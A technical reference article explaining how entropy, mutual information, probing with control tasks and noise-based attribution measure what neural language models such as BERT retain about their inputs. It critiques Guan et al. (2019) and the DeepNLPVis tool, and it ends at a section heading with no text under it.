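# Information-theoretic methods for interpreting neural language models

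## Entropy, mutual information and the questions they answer about a language model

Information-theoretic methods for interpreting neural language models measure, usually in bits, how much information the inside of a network carries about something a researcher can name, such as a word of the input, a grammatical category, or the answer the network is about to give. The quantities come from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. Since about 2019, researchers have applied them to the long lists of numbers a language model computes between its input and output, which nobody can interpret just by looking.

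A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors it receives, and in most modern models each token's new vector depends partly on the surrounding tokens. The model's output comes from the last layer, and may be a prediction of the next word or a judgement of whether a film review is favourable. The vector that a layer computes for a token or sentence is called a representation, or in some papers a hidden state. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that many early studies examined, has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each representation.

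Information-theoretic methods build on two earlier practices for explaining such models. One is attribution, which scores each input word or feature by how much it matters to a prediction. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, worked on images, where the scores form a heatmap over the pixels, and they point out that attribution has no ground truth. If the heatmap for a photograph of a locomotive highlights the tracks and not the engine, the method may be wrong, or the network may really be recognising locomotives by their tracks.

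Researchers use probing to look for a property inside a network. They freeze the model, run annotated text through it, and train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the annotation (such as part of speech) from the model's representations alone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019. They write that it left a rich catalogue of information present in model activations, and that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

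Gradient-based maps score a word by how sharply a small change to it would move the network's values, and these scores have no natural unit. In a map shown in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), one layer stands out only because its parameters are large. Mutual information avoids this problem because it stays the same under any reversible rescaling of the numbers, a property that *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) includes in its definition of mutual information.

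### The quantities, and one example

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable $T$ that takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$,

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among 16 equally likely tags has 4, and a foregone conclusion has 0. Conditional entropy, $H(T\mid R)$, is the average uncertainty about $T$ that remains for someone who knows $R$. Mutual information is the difference between the two,

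$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R),$$

or the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. It is symmetric, as Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, spell out: knowing $R$ removes exactly as many bits of uncertainty about $T$ as knowing $T$ removes about $R$.

Take the word *love*, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use to show that part of speech can depend on the sentence. It is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love it". Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that it is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. The entropy of its tag is then 1 bit. Now suppose that the word's representation in context always justifies 90% confidence in one tag, noun for half of the occurrences and verb for the rest. The remaining uncertainty is

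$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

so the mutual information between representation and tag is 0.531 bits. Ninety per cent confidence sounds like most of the answer, but it removes only a little more than half of the uncertainty.

That figure assumes an ideal reader of the representation. A real probe falls short, and cross-entropy and KL divergence measure by how much. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits a model's predictions cost: each time the probe gave probability $q$ to the tag that turned out to be right, it pays $-\log_2 q$. KL divergence is the extra cost of using one probability distribution in place of another. Writing $p$ for the true distribution of tags given a representation and $q$ for the probe's version of it,

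$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid r)\big).$$

KL divergence is never negative, so cross-entropy is never lower than the true conditional entropy. A probe for *love* with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits therefore gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits on the mutual information. The bound is 0.131 bits below the true value because of the probe's KL error, not because the representation lacks that information.

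A probe can have a loss of 0.6 bits because it is underconfident, always assigning a probability of about 73% to the likelier tag, or because it is overconfident, assigning about 98%. In both cases it picks the right tag 90% of the time, as often as the ideal reader does, so measuring accuracy would not reveal either fault.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits, from the frequencies of 16 tags in an annotated corpus. Their probe on BERT representations had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on a test set of about 25,000 tokens. The mutual information between the representations and the tags is therefore at least 3.38 bits, give or take the sampling error in both estimates.

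Mutual information can also be written as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their marginal distributions, as in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). This form measures how much information is lost by treating the two variables as independent.

The last piece of theory is the data-processing inequality. No function of a variable can carry more mutual information about a target than the variable itself:

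$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R)) \quad \text{for any function } c.$$

Rounding a representation or discarding half of it can lose information about the tag but never add any. Each layer of a network is a function of the layer below, so a whole layer cannot carry more information about the input sentence than the layer below did. A single token's vector can carry more than it did in the layer below because it takes in information from neighbouring tokens, so the vector for *love* may well become more informative about its own tag. The data processing inequality also does not distinguish between information that is easy to extract and information that only a very large probe could recover.

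### Which two variables?

Mutual information is always between two variables, and it is easy to lose track of which two. Methods that use different pairs answer different questions.

Guan and colleagues measure how much of each input word a layer keeps. They use the conditional entropy of the word given the hidden state, which measures the information about the word that the layer has discarded. For a single sentence, the layer has discarded nothing if no other input would have produced the same hidden state, and a lot if a wide range of inputs would have. The measurement does not use the network's prediction.

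To find out which words a prediction needs, a researcher has to interfere with the network. Schulz and colleagues do so for images, and Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, do so for BERT. They mix noise into a representation $R$ to get a degraded copy $Z$, and search for the mixture that maximises

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(R;Z),$$

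where $Y$ is the output and $\beta$ sets the price of each bit let through. The formula is an information bottleneck, a constraint that keeps as little of the input as possible while preserving what the output needs. It contains two pairs of variables. The pair with $Y$ keeps the prediction intact, while the attribution scores come from the other pair: a token's score is the number of bits about its representation that survive the noise.

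Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information a representation carries about a linguistic property, so their two variables are the representation and a linguist's annotation, as in the example of *love*. The model never sees the annotation, and its prediction might not depend on it.

These questions can have different answers for the same word. Suppose a model that classifies reviews as favourable or not reads "The film, which opened on Friday, is a bore". A middle layer may retain almost all the information about *Friday*, and its representation of the word may clearly identify it as a proper noun. But the word's attribution should be close to zero, because the review can be classified without it. Guan and colleagues draw part of this distinction, between the information of a word that goes into a hidden state and the word's numerical contribution to the final output.

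### Why researchers work with bounds

Researchers cannot compute these quantities directly for a neural network, because the formulas require probabilities and researchers have only samples. Estimating the probabilities by counting works well for coins and tags but fails for representations. A representation consists of hundreds of real numbers that depend on the entire sentence, so the same vector hardly ever occurs twice. A table of counts would show each vector with exactly one tag, so the estimated conditional entropy would be zero and the representation would look perfectly informative about anything.

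The network can easily compute a hidden state from a sentence, but Guan and colleagues need the probability of a word given the hidden state, which they call intractable to calculate. Schulz and colleagues need the overall distribution of the noisy copy, which would require integrating over every representation the layer could produce.

One workaround is to discretize the vectors. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) sorts up to a million representations of 1,000 chosen words into many clusters and estimates mutual information from the cluster labels. Each label is a function of the vector, so by the data-processing inequality the labels carry at most as much information as the vectors.

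McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that any lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution cannot exceed the order of $\ln N$ for $N$ samples. Certifying each additional bit therefore multiplies the data required. The limit hardly matters for 16 part-of-speech tags, which carry at most 4 bits, but it matters a great deal when measuring the information shared between whole sentences and whole layers.

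The remaining option is to bound the true mutual information from one side. Poole and colleagues describe the two standard ways to do this, each of which substitutes an approximation for a distribution the researcher doesn't have.

For a lower bound, a trained predictor takes the place of the unknown conditional distribution:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

The probe for *love* did this. We can compute the bound without knowing anything about the network, but we need the entropy of the target, which is easy to estimate for a set of tags and usually infeasible for something like a sentence. Poole and colleagues note that even without this entropy, we can compare how much information two variables carry about the same target, because the entropy cancels. I would add that, by the same algebra, the comparison is fair only if the two predictors fall short of the ideal by about the same amount.

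For an upper bound, an approximation $q(z)$ takes the place of the unknown overall distribution $p(z)$:

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid r)\,\|\,q(z)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid r)\,\|\,q(z)\big).$$

This works only if the conditional distribution $p(z\mid r)$ is available. Schulz and colleagues have it because they chose the noise they added, so they know exactly how $Z$ varies for a given $R$. For $q(z)$ they use a normal distribution with the mean and variance they measured at that layer, treating every dimension as independent. The dimensions are not independent, but this error can only raise the estimate.

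The same thing happens with *love*. If a researcher knew the 90% figures exactly but wrongly believed that nouns make up 60% of the cases, the formula would give 0.560 bits instead of 0.531. The extra 0.029 bits are the KL divergence between the true fifty-fifty split and the mistaken 60–40 one.

A high lower bound on mutual information shows that the information is there, but a low one may only show that the probe was poor. An upper bound is informative when it is low. If an image region scores zero bits, Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that the network does not need it for the prediction, though they concede that the network might still use it without added noise. Some estimators are not bounds at all. Poole and colleagues show that MINE, a popular neural estimator, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound as it is usually run.

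### Control tasks and selectivity

Most early probing papers reported accuracy rather than bits, and did not establish how much of that accuracy came from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. High accuracy on part-of-speech tagging might therefore mean that the representation encodes parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned to tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe learning to pair the vector for "walk" with "verb", like a dictionary entry, without using the word's role in its sentence.

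A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. It keeps the words and the set of labels but makes the link between them arbitrary. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave every word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If *dog* is assigned "past-tense verb", then every *dog* in the corpus is labelled a past-tense verb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

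They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 model with two layers that take context into account. These are their results for part of speech, in per cent, from its first such layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on the meaningless one. On a harder task, finding each word's grammatical parent, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random labels (93.0) than on the real ones (92.3). Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

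Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer is more accurate than one on its second (97.2 vs. 96.6) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). As an alternative hypothesis, Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to pick out in the first layer and that probes there rely on it. The experiment does not settle this.

Pimentel and colleagues do not accept the remedy, since they see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations.

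Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. With the shuffled labels as the control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Selectivity here is measured in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

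## How much of each input word a layer keeps (Guan et al., 2019)

Guan and colleagues wanted to measure how much information about each input word each layer of a language model keeps, in a way that would let researchers compare layers and whole models. Existing methods did not allow this. They included gradient-based maps; inversion-based methods, which try to reconstruct the input from a layer's features; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one unit in the network and passes a relevance score backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs.

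Guan et al. argue that all three methods rest on heuristic assumptions about what makes an input important, and that this causes two faults. First, the scores can't be compared across layers. The gradient map, for example, highlighted one layer only because its parameters were large. Second, the methods apply too narrowly. Gradient methods need smooth activations, and inversion methods, which come from computer vision, assume that a layer's features can be turned back into an image.

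They turned these faults into two requirements. Coherency means "consistent explanations across different neurons, layers, and models". In a language model, the neurons correspond to timestamps, the successive positions at which the network reads or writes a word. Generality means that a measure should, by definition, place few restrictions on the model's architecture or task. They chose mutual information because its definition assumes very little about the network, and because other researchers had proved that it is equitable, meaning it does not favour associations of a particular shape. Neither requirement covers accuracy, so a measure could satisfy both and still misjudge what a layer retains.

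### From a corpus to a single word

Write a sentence as $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, where $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, the vector of $K$ numbers that the network receives in place of the word. A layer computes the representation $s=\Phi(x)$. Over a whole corpus, the layer retains

$$I(X;S)=H(X)-H(X\mid S)$$

about its input. $H(X)$ is the same whichever layer one examines, so the layers differ only in $H(X\mid S)$, the information they discard. That quantity is an average over individual sentences:

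$$H(X\mid S)=\int p(s)\,H(X\mid s)\,ds,\qquad H(X\mid s)=-\int p(x'\mid s)\log p(x'\mid s)\,dx'.$$

Here $p(x'\mid s)$ is the probability that the input was $x'$, given that the layer produced $s$. Two sentences hardly ever produce exactly the same vector, so if we took the formula literally, nearly every layer would discard nothing. The measure becomes informative only when we count nearly identical vectors as the same representation, which requires choosing how close they must be.

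The last step splits the sentence's entropy into a sum over words:

$$H(X\mid s)=\sum_i H(X_i\mid s).$$

Guan and colleagues justify summing over words by assuming that the input words are independent, as other attribution methods do. The proof in their supplement needs the stronger assumption that the words are independent given the representation, because it factorises $p(x\mid s)$. This can fail even if the words are independent of each other. For example, if a layer adds up its inputs, the last word can be worked out from the sum and the other words. In general, the sum over words is at least as large as the true entropy of the sentence given the representation.

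The adding layer also shows what kind of "keeping" the method measures. *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper on image networks with the same senior author, uses it as a toy example. Every pixel contributes to the sum, but no single pixel can be reconstructed from it. The paper therefore defines two quantities. Strict information discarding, which is close to the measure for words, concerns how much of the input is used to compute a layer's features. Reconstruction uncertainty concerns how much of the input a separate decoder network can recover from those features. A word that scores well on the first affects the layer's features, but they may not contain enough information to identify the word.

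### Noise in place of the unknown distribution

Guan and colleagues approximate the intractable $p(x_i\mid s)$ with a cloud of noise around the word's embedding. They add to each embedding a random vector $\varepsilon_i$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in all $K$ directions, giving $\tilde x_i=x_i+\varepsilon_i$. Then they look for the largest clouds that leave the representation roughly where it was, by minimising

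$$L(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\|\Phi(\tilde x)-s\|^2-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n H(\tilde X_i\mid s).$$

The first term is the average squared distance the noise moves the representation. The second rewards uncertainty about the words, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The supplement illustrates this with the sentence "It is very funny!". The embedding of *It* can vary widely without much effect on the representation, so its $\sigma$ is large, while the $\sigma$ of *funny* is small.

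*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) applies the idea to image classifiers and writes the trade-off as a hard limit, maximising the entropy while keeping the squared change in the layer's features below a small number $\tau$. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) uses the same entropy for each pixel.

The entropy of normally distributed noise has a simple formula,

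$$H(\tilde X_i\mid s)=\frac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e)+K\log\sigma_i,$$

so a researcher only needs to find the $\sigma_i$. Substituting the formula, dropping the constant and dividing by $K\lambda$ gives

$$L(\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^n(-\log\sigma_i)+\frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\frac{\|\Phi(\tilde x)-s\|^2}{\sigma_S^2}.$$

Guan and colleagues divide by $\sigma_S^2$, the variance of the layer's representation, so that layers with large values do not look more sensitive than they are. They estimate this variance by sampling. The division is an added step that does not follow from the algebra.

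The result only approximates the conditional entropy. The noise is centered on the actual sentence, so it misses distant sentences with a similar representation. It is also independent for each word, so it misses changes to two words that would cancel out. Both omissions make the discarded information look smaller. But the noise also covers points in embedding space that don't correspond to any word, which can make the discarded information look larger. Guan and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that they "roughly assume" that the probability of a noisy input is close to that of the noisy representation it produces. Because the errors can either raise or lower the result, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

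The advantage in generality is also smaller in practice than in theory, because the usual way of finding $\sigma$ needs derivatives even though the definition does not. Ma and colleagues write the noisy input as the original plus $\sigma$ times a standard random vector so that they can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\sigma$, which requires differentiating through the network. The software library *interpret text* implements the word measure, but its implementation accepts only a trained BERT model.

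### The small-noise case

The following derivation is this reference's own and does not come from Guan and colleagues. If the noise is small, the layer is approximately linear around the sentence. Let $J_i$ be the layer's Jacobian for word $i$, a table of the derivatives of every number in the representation with respect to every number in the word's embedding. Its Frobenius norm, $\|J_i\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The noise moves the representation by about $\sum_i J_i\varepsilon_i$, and since the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and average to zero,

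$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\|\Phi(\tilde x)-s\|^2\approx\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\|J_i\|_F^2.$$

This step is standard. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses the same first-order expansion for noise on a language model's input embeddings, and *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) derives the same squared norm for noisy observations in networks that predict future states. The loss now separates into one piece per word:

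$$L(\sigma)\approx\sum_i\left(-\log\sigma_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\|J_i\|_F^2}{K\lambda\,\sigma_S^2}\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{K\lambda\,\sigma_S^2}{2\,\|J_i\|_F^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad-\log\sigma_i=\log\frac{\|J_i\|_F}{\sigma_S}-\frac12\log\frac{K\lambda}{2}.$$

The score is the logarithm of a gradient norm, corrected for the scale of the layer, plus a constant that is the same for every word and layer if $\lambda$ is fixed.

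Suppose a toy layer takes two words, each with a one-number embedding, and computes $s=4x_1+x_2$. If the layer's variance is 1 and $\lambda=0.02$, the optimal noise level is 0.025 for the first word and 0.1 for the second. The noise level for the first word is a quarter as large because the layer is four times as sensitive to that word. By this measure, the layer therefore discards 2 fewer bits about the first word than about the second. Multiplying the layer's output by ten leaves both noise levels unchanged, because the gradients and $\sigma_S$ all grow tenfold.

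The correction therefore removes the fault that Guan and colleagues found in gradient maps. Ma and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16, an image classifier, by dividing the parameters of one layer by four and multiplying the weights of the next by four, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient-based maps changed in magnitude, while Ma and colleagues' measures stayed consistent.

But dividing an ordinary gradient by $\sigma_S$ would do the same. Within a single layer, $\sigma_S$ is the same for every word, so for small noise the information measure ranks words exactly as the Frobenius norm of the gradient does. Guan and colleagues used a slightly different gradient score, the average absolute derivative, and did not compare against a rescaled gradient, so we can't tell from their comparison how much of the improvement comes from information theory and how much from the rescaling.

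The measure can still differ from a gradient when the noise is not small. Suppose a word affects the layer only through a unit that is switched off for this sentence. The gradient for that word is zero, and in the linear case its optimal noise would be infinite. In the actual network, large enough noise would switch the unit on and change the representation, which would stop $\sigma$ from growing.

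How much this matters depends on $\lambda$. At the optimum of the linear case, each word contributes the same amount, $K\lambda\sigma_S^2/2$, to the squared disturbance. For a ten-word sentence with 768 numbers per embedding, the total is $3{,}840\,\lambda$ times the layer's variance, so keeping it under 1% of that variance requires $\lambda$ to be about 0.0000026 or less. The linear case is a poor guide when $\lambda$ is much larger.

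The correction also handles only a uniform change of scale. Suppose one layer computes $(10x_1,x_2)$ and the next computes $(x_1,10x_2)$, with inputs of variance 1. Each layer's output determines the other's exactly, so the true information about each word is unchanged, but the score for the second word rises by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Real mutual information cannot rise from one layer to the next in this way, by the data-processing inequality.

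A different normalisation can change what the score measures. Ma and colleagues divide by how far a layer moves under a fixed small noise on all pixels, and adjust $\lambda$ for each layer until the disturbance is 1.5 times that amount. By the same small-noise algebra, the layer's overall sensitivity cancels, so the score depends only on how unevenly that sensitivity is spread over the pixels. If every pixel mattered equally, all layers of all networks would get the same score. This may be why they found similar values for networks trained to classify images and networks trained to reconstruct them, although a reconstructing network has to retain detail that a classifier can drop.

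### Why the scale of the embeddings matters

The entropy in these formulas is differential entropy, the version for continuous variables. Its value depends on the units of the variable and can be negative. In the toy example, the two words have entropies of about −3.3 and −1.3 bits, so these values cannot be literal amounts of information that the layer discards.

Doubling every embedding in a model and halving the weights that multiply them leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it doubles the optimal $\sigma_i$. This adds $K$ bits to the entropy of each word, or 768 bits for BERT-sized embeddings. Mutual information would not change, because $H(X)$ would rise by the same amount. But Guan and colleagues treat $H(X)$ as a constant, and their saliency maps show $\sigma_i$ directly.

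That does not matter when comparing layers of one model, since they all receive the same embeddings. But two models with different embeddings have different values of $H(X)$, so a difference in $\sigma$ between them may come from the scale of the embeddings. Coherency was supposed to guarantee, among other things, that models could be compared.

### Which attributes of a word survive

A layer might retain the exact word *unhappiness*, or little more than that it was a noun or a negative emotion. To distinguish these cases, Guan and colleagues represent an attribute $c$ by a set of words $X_c$ that share it, taken from Microsoft Concept Graph and cleaned by hand. They then compute

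$$A_i=\log p(x_i\mid s)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\in X_i}\log p(x'\mid s),$$

$$A_c=\mathbb{E}_{x'\in X_c}\log p(x'\mid s)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\in X_i}\log p(x'\mid s).$$

$A_i$ compares the actual word with random words, given the representation, and $A_c$ compares the words that share the attribute with random words. The difference, $r_{i,c}=A_i-A_c$, is the word's information beyond what it shares with the attribute. If $r_{i,c}$ is small, the layer represents the word much like the others that share the attribute.

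They tried this on *unhappiness* in the phrase "domestic tension and unhappiness", using four models trained to classify film reviews. In every model $r_{i,c}$ fell with depth, and they conclude that later layers rely more on attributes. Negative emotion was the most used attribute in all the models except a Transformer trained from scratch, which hardly distinguished between attributes. They suggest that this may be why it performed poorly.

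There is a simpler explanation, which again is not in the paper. The random-word terms cancel in the subtraction. If $p(x'\mid s)$ is the fitted noise distribution, as the method's own equations imply, then

$$r_{i,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'\in X_c}\|x'-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared distance between the word's embedding and those of the words in the set, and it is the same for every layer. If $\sigma_i$ doubles from one layer to the next, $r_{i,c}$ falls to a quarter for every attribute. The fall with depth therefore restates the finding that $\sigma_i$ grows. The ranking of attributes depends only on which words' input embeddings are closest to that of *unhappiness*. The Transformer's failure to distinguish attributes would then come from its embeddings.

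### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues began with a task whose solution they knew, reversing random strings of the letters a, b, c and d. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state, with an attention mechanism for looking back at the input. Its test accuracy was 81.21%. They fitted $\sigma$ for the last hidden layer at each timestamp and plotted the values as a saliency map, a shaded grid with one row per timestamp and one column per input word.

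In one row, the decoder, which writes the output, has just received *b* as its third input. According to the map, the layer then mainly encodes *a*, *b* and *c* from the original string, along with the *c* and *b* most recently fed to the decoder. This is plausible, because the network can use its latest letters to find its place in the original string and look up the next letter. Maps from the gradient method, a perturbation method designed for images and Integrated Gradients, a more advanced gradient method, showed the same pattern less clearly. LRP showed no clear pattern. Clarity was judged by eye, and later work has criticised the paper for lacking quantitative evaluation.

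Guan and colleagues next trained a four-layer bidirectional LSTM to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the SST-2 dataset. For each layer, they joined all the hidden states into one vector and computed the map. Information about the words gradually decreased with depth. Any correct measure should show this decrease, by the data-processing inequality, so the result is mainly a check on the measure. The gradient, LRP and Integrated Gradients maps failed the check, and the perturbation map passed but was much noisier.

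Guan et al. then varied L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, in a small Transformer with three layers and 256 numbers per embedding. With a penalty weight of $10^{-4}$, the last hidden layer encoded only the word *rare* from one review. Halving the penalty added *charm*, but *memorable* was still missing. They suggest that developers could use such maps to see when the penalty is too strong. Accuracy on held-out data could also reveal this, but not which words the model had lost. If the penalty also shrank the embeddings, that would have lowered $\sigma$ and made the models appear to keep more, so it cannot explain the missing words.

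The largest comparison covered four models and three datasets. The datasets were SST-2, CoLA, where a model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. One of the models was a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. BERT was the only one of the four pre-trained on large amounts of text.

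| Model | SST-2, accuracy | CoLA, Matthews correlation | QQP, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.23% | 0.611 | 91.29% |
| Transformer | 82.45% | 0.156 | 76.37% |
| LSTM | 84.86% | 0.130 | 86.58% |
| CNN | 82.00% | 0.099 | 80.99% |

A Matthews correlation of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so the three smaller models learned little about acceptability.

These scores and the fitted $\sigma$ values are measurements. Guan and colleagues also counted the words that each model used most in 100 sampled SST-2 sentences. BERT's included *film*, *little* and *comedy*, whereas the other models mostly used words like *and*, *the* and *a*. They also found that during training, mutual information stayed fairly stable in BERT, with adjustments in the last few layers, while in the LSTM it rose and then fell.

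Most of the other findings come from reading individual saliency maps. In one review, BERT discarded *to* and *it* in its early layers and *enough* near the end, but kept *charm* and *memorable*. The LSTM concentrated on the first half of the sentence and lost *memorable*. The Transformer kept *to* about as much as *bird*. More generally, the LSTM and CNN seemed to use runs of consecutive words, while BERT and the Transformer seemed to use separate pieces of the sentence. The CNN did not show the usual decline with depth because four of its layers run in parallel.

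Guan et al. conclude that BERT performs well because it discards meaningless words early, uses word attributes sensibly and changes little during fine-tuning. The experiments do not establish this. BERT differs from the other models in its pre-training as well as in its maps, and nobody tested whether making a model discard fewer stopwords lowers its accuracy. The explanation is also odd for CoLA, which tests grammatical acceptability, because removing a stopword can make a sentence unacceptable, as when "She is fond of cats" becomes "She is fond cats."

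### DeepNLPVis

Xiting Wang, who worked on the original measure, later helped turn it into an interactive tool for people who build text classifiers. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li et al., 2022) describes the tool, DeepNLPVis, which lets a developer move between a whole training set, single sentences and single words. The team designed it after a survey with 38 usable responses and interviews with five experts.

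They changed the pair of variables. A word's contribution at a layer is now the mutual information between its representation $h$ at that layer and the model's prediction score $y$, so it concerns the word's part in the prediction. To estimate it, they add noise to $h$ and compute the average change in the score,

$$\Delta y_i=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon_i}\left[\frac{\phi(h+\varepsilon_i)-y}{\sigma_y}\right],$$

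where $\phi$ stands for the remaining layers and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the score. The size of the change is the word's contribution. The sign gives its polarity, meaning the class it supports: if noise on a word lowers the score for "positive", the word was evidence for "positive". They treat changes smaller than 0.02 as irrelevant to either class, a threshold that works for short texts. On longer ones, the experts preferred 0.03 to 0.05.

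The sign of the average change in score must depend on non-linearity more complicated than an S-shaped curve applied to a linear function. In a purely linear model, noise symmetric around zero would produce no change on average. If the linear score were then passed through the usual S-shaped curve, noise on any word would on average pull the result towards 0.5, so every word would seem to support the predicted class. However, the tool's displays show some words supporting the opposite class.

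The new pair of variables gives different results for BERT. *Film* was among the words BERT used most in the earlier count on SST-2. In DeepNLPVis, the contributions of *film* and *movie* fall slowly up to layer 10 and then rapidly, while that of *laughs* rises in the last few layers. A layer can keep *film*, like *Friday* in the invented review, without the word affecting the predicted sentiment.

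Li and colleagues also added relations between words, which the original measure did not cover. For each word, they compute a context vector that lists how much information the word's representation contains about every word in the sentence. In the first layer, a word's representation contains information only about itself. In deeper layers, neighbouring words take in information from each other and their context vectors become similar. The tool groups such neighbours into phrases. For words that are not adjacent, it estimates the mutual information between one word's representation in a layer and the other's in the next layer. It draws the strongest 5% of these links as curves, along with any others that help explain a change in a word's contribution or polarity. In one example, *good* becomes negative at layer 6 after taking in information from *n't*.

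In the first case study, an expert examined a BERT model with 93.23% accuracy on SST-2. One negative review said that if a "sappy script" was the best the contest received, the rejected ones must be terrible. At layer 6, the phrase around *best* counted as positive. At layer 7, it turned negative after receiving information from *if*. The expert took this as a sign that the model understood the construction. This interpretation is based on one sentence, and the expert did not test it by removing *if*.

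The tool was more convincing at finding faults in the data. BERT treated *dvd* as a strongly negative word, and the expert found it in 39 negative training sentences and only 14 positive ones. He removed *dvd* and one other misleading word from the data, corrected two inconsistent labels and fine-tuned the model again. The model then correctly classified eight sentences that it had previously got wrong. Because he made all four changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Counting words by label would also have exposed *dvd*, but it could not have traced the word's influence through the layers to a particular mistake, as the tool did.

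The same expert noticed that *love*, *little* and *bad* did not contribute much in the last two layers. He inserted a small trainable module into the last four layers, and accuracy rose to 93.92%. A second expert compared BERT with an LSTM that used ELMo's representations, and saw that the LSTM moved information mostly between nearby words. Training the LSTM to imitate BERT's outputs raised its accuracy from 88.53% to 89.33%.

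Li and colleagues call these test accuracies, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of sentences only in the 872-sentence validation set, not in the 1,821-sentence test set. If they are validation accuracies, the gains are six and seven sentences, smaller than the sampling error of about one percentage point in each accuracy. Li and colleagues also report no comparison with developers who made similar changes without the tool.

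In a third study, BERT classified news articles into four categories with 94.79% accuracy. It most often confused business with science and technology. In a misclassified business story about Google's stock market flotation, BERT treated *google* as a technology word from the first layers, and at layer 10 this information reached the token used for classification.

The five experts liked the tool, though they had helped to set its requirements. They needed about 25 minutes to learn it. Computing the measure for a whole training set takes so long that Li and colleagues do it in advance. The experts also warned that the displays would become cluttered for models such as GPT-3, which have dozens of layers and take inputs of hundreds or thousands of words.

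## Which words a prediction needs, found by adding noise inside BERT (Jiang et al., 2020)

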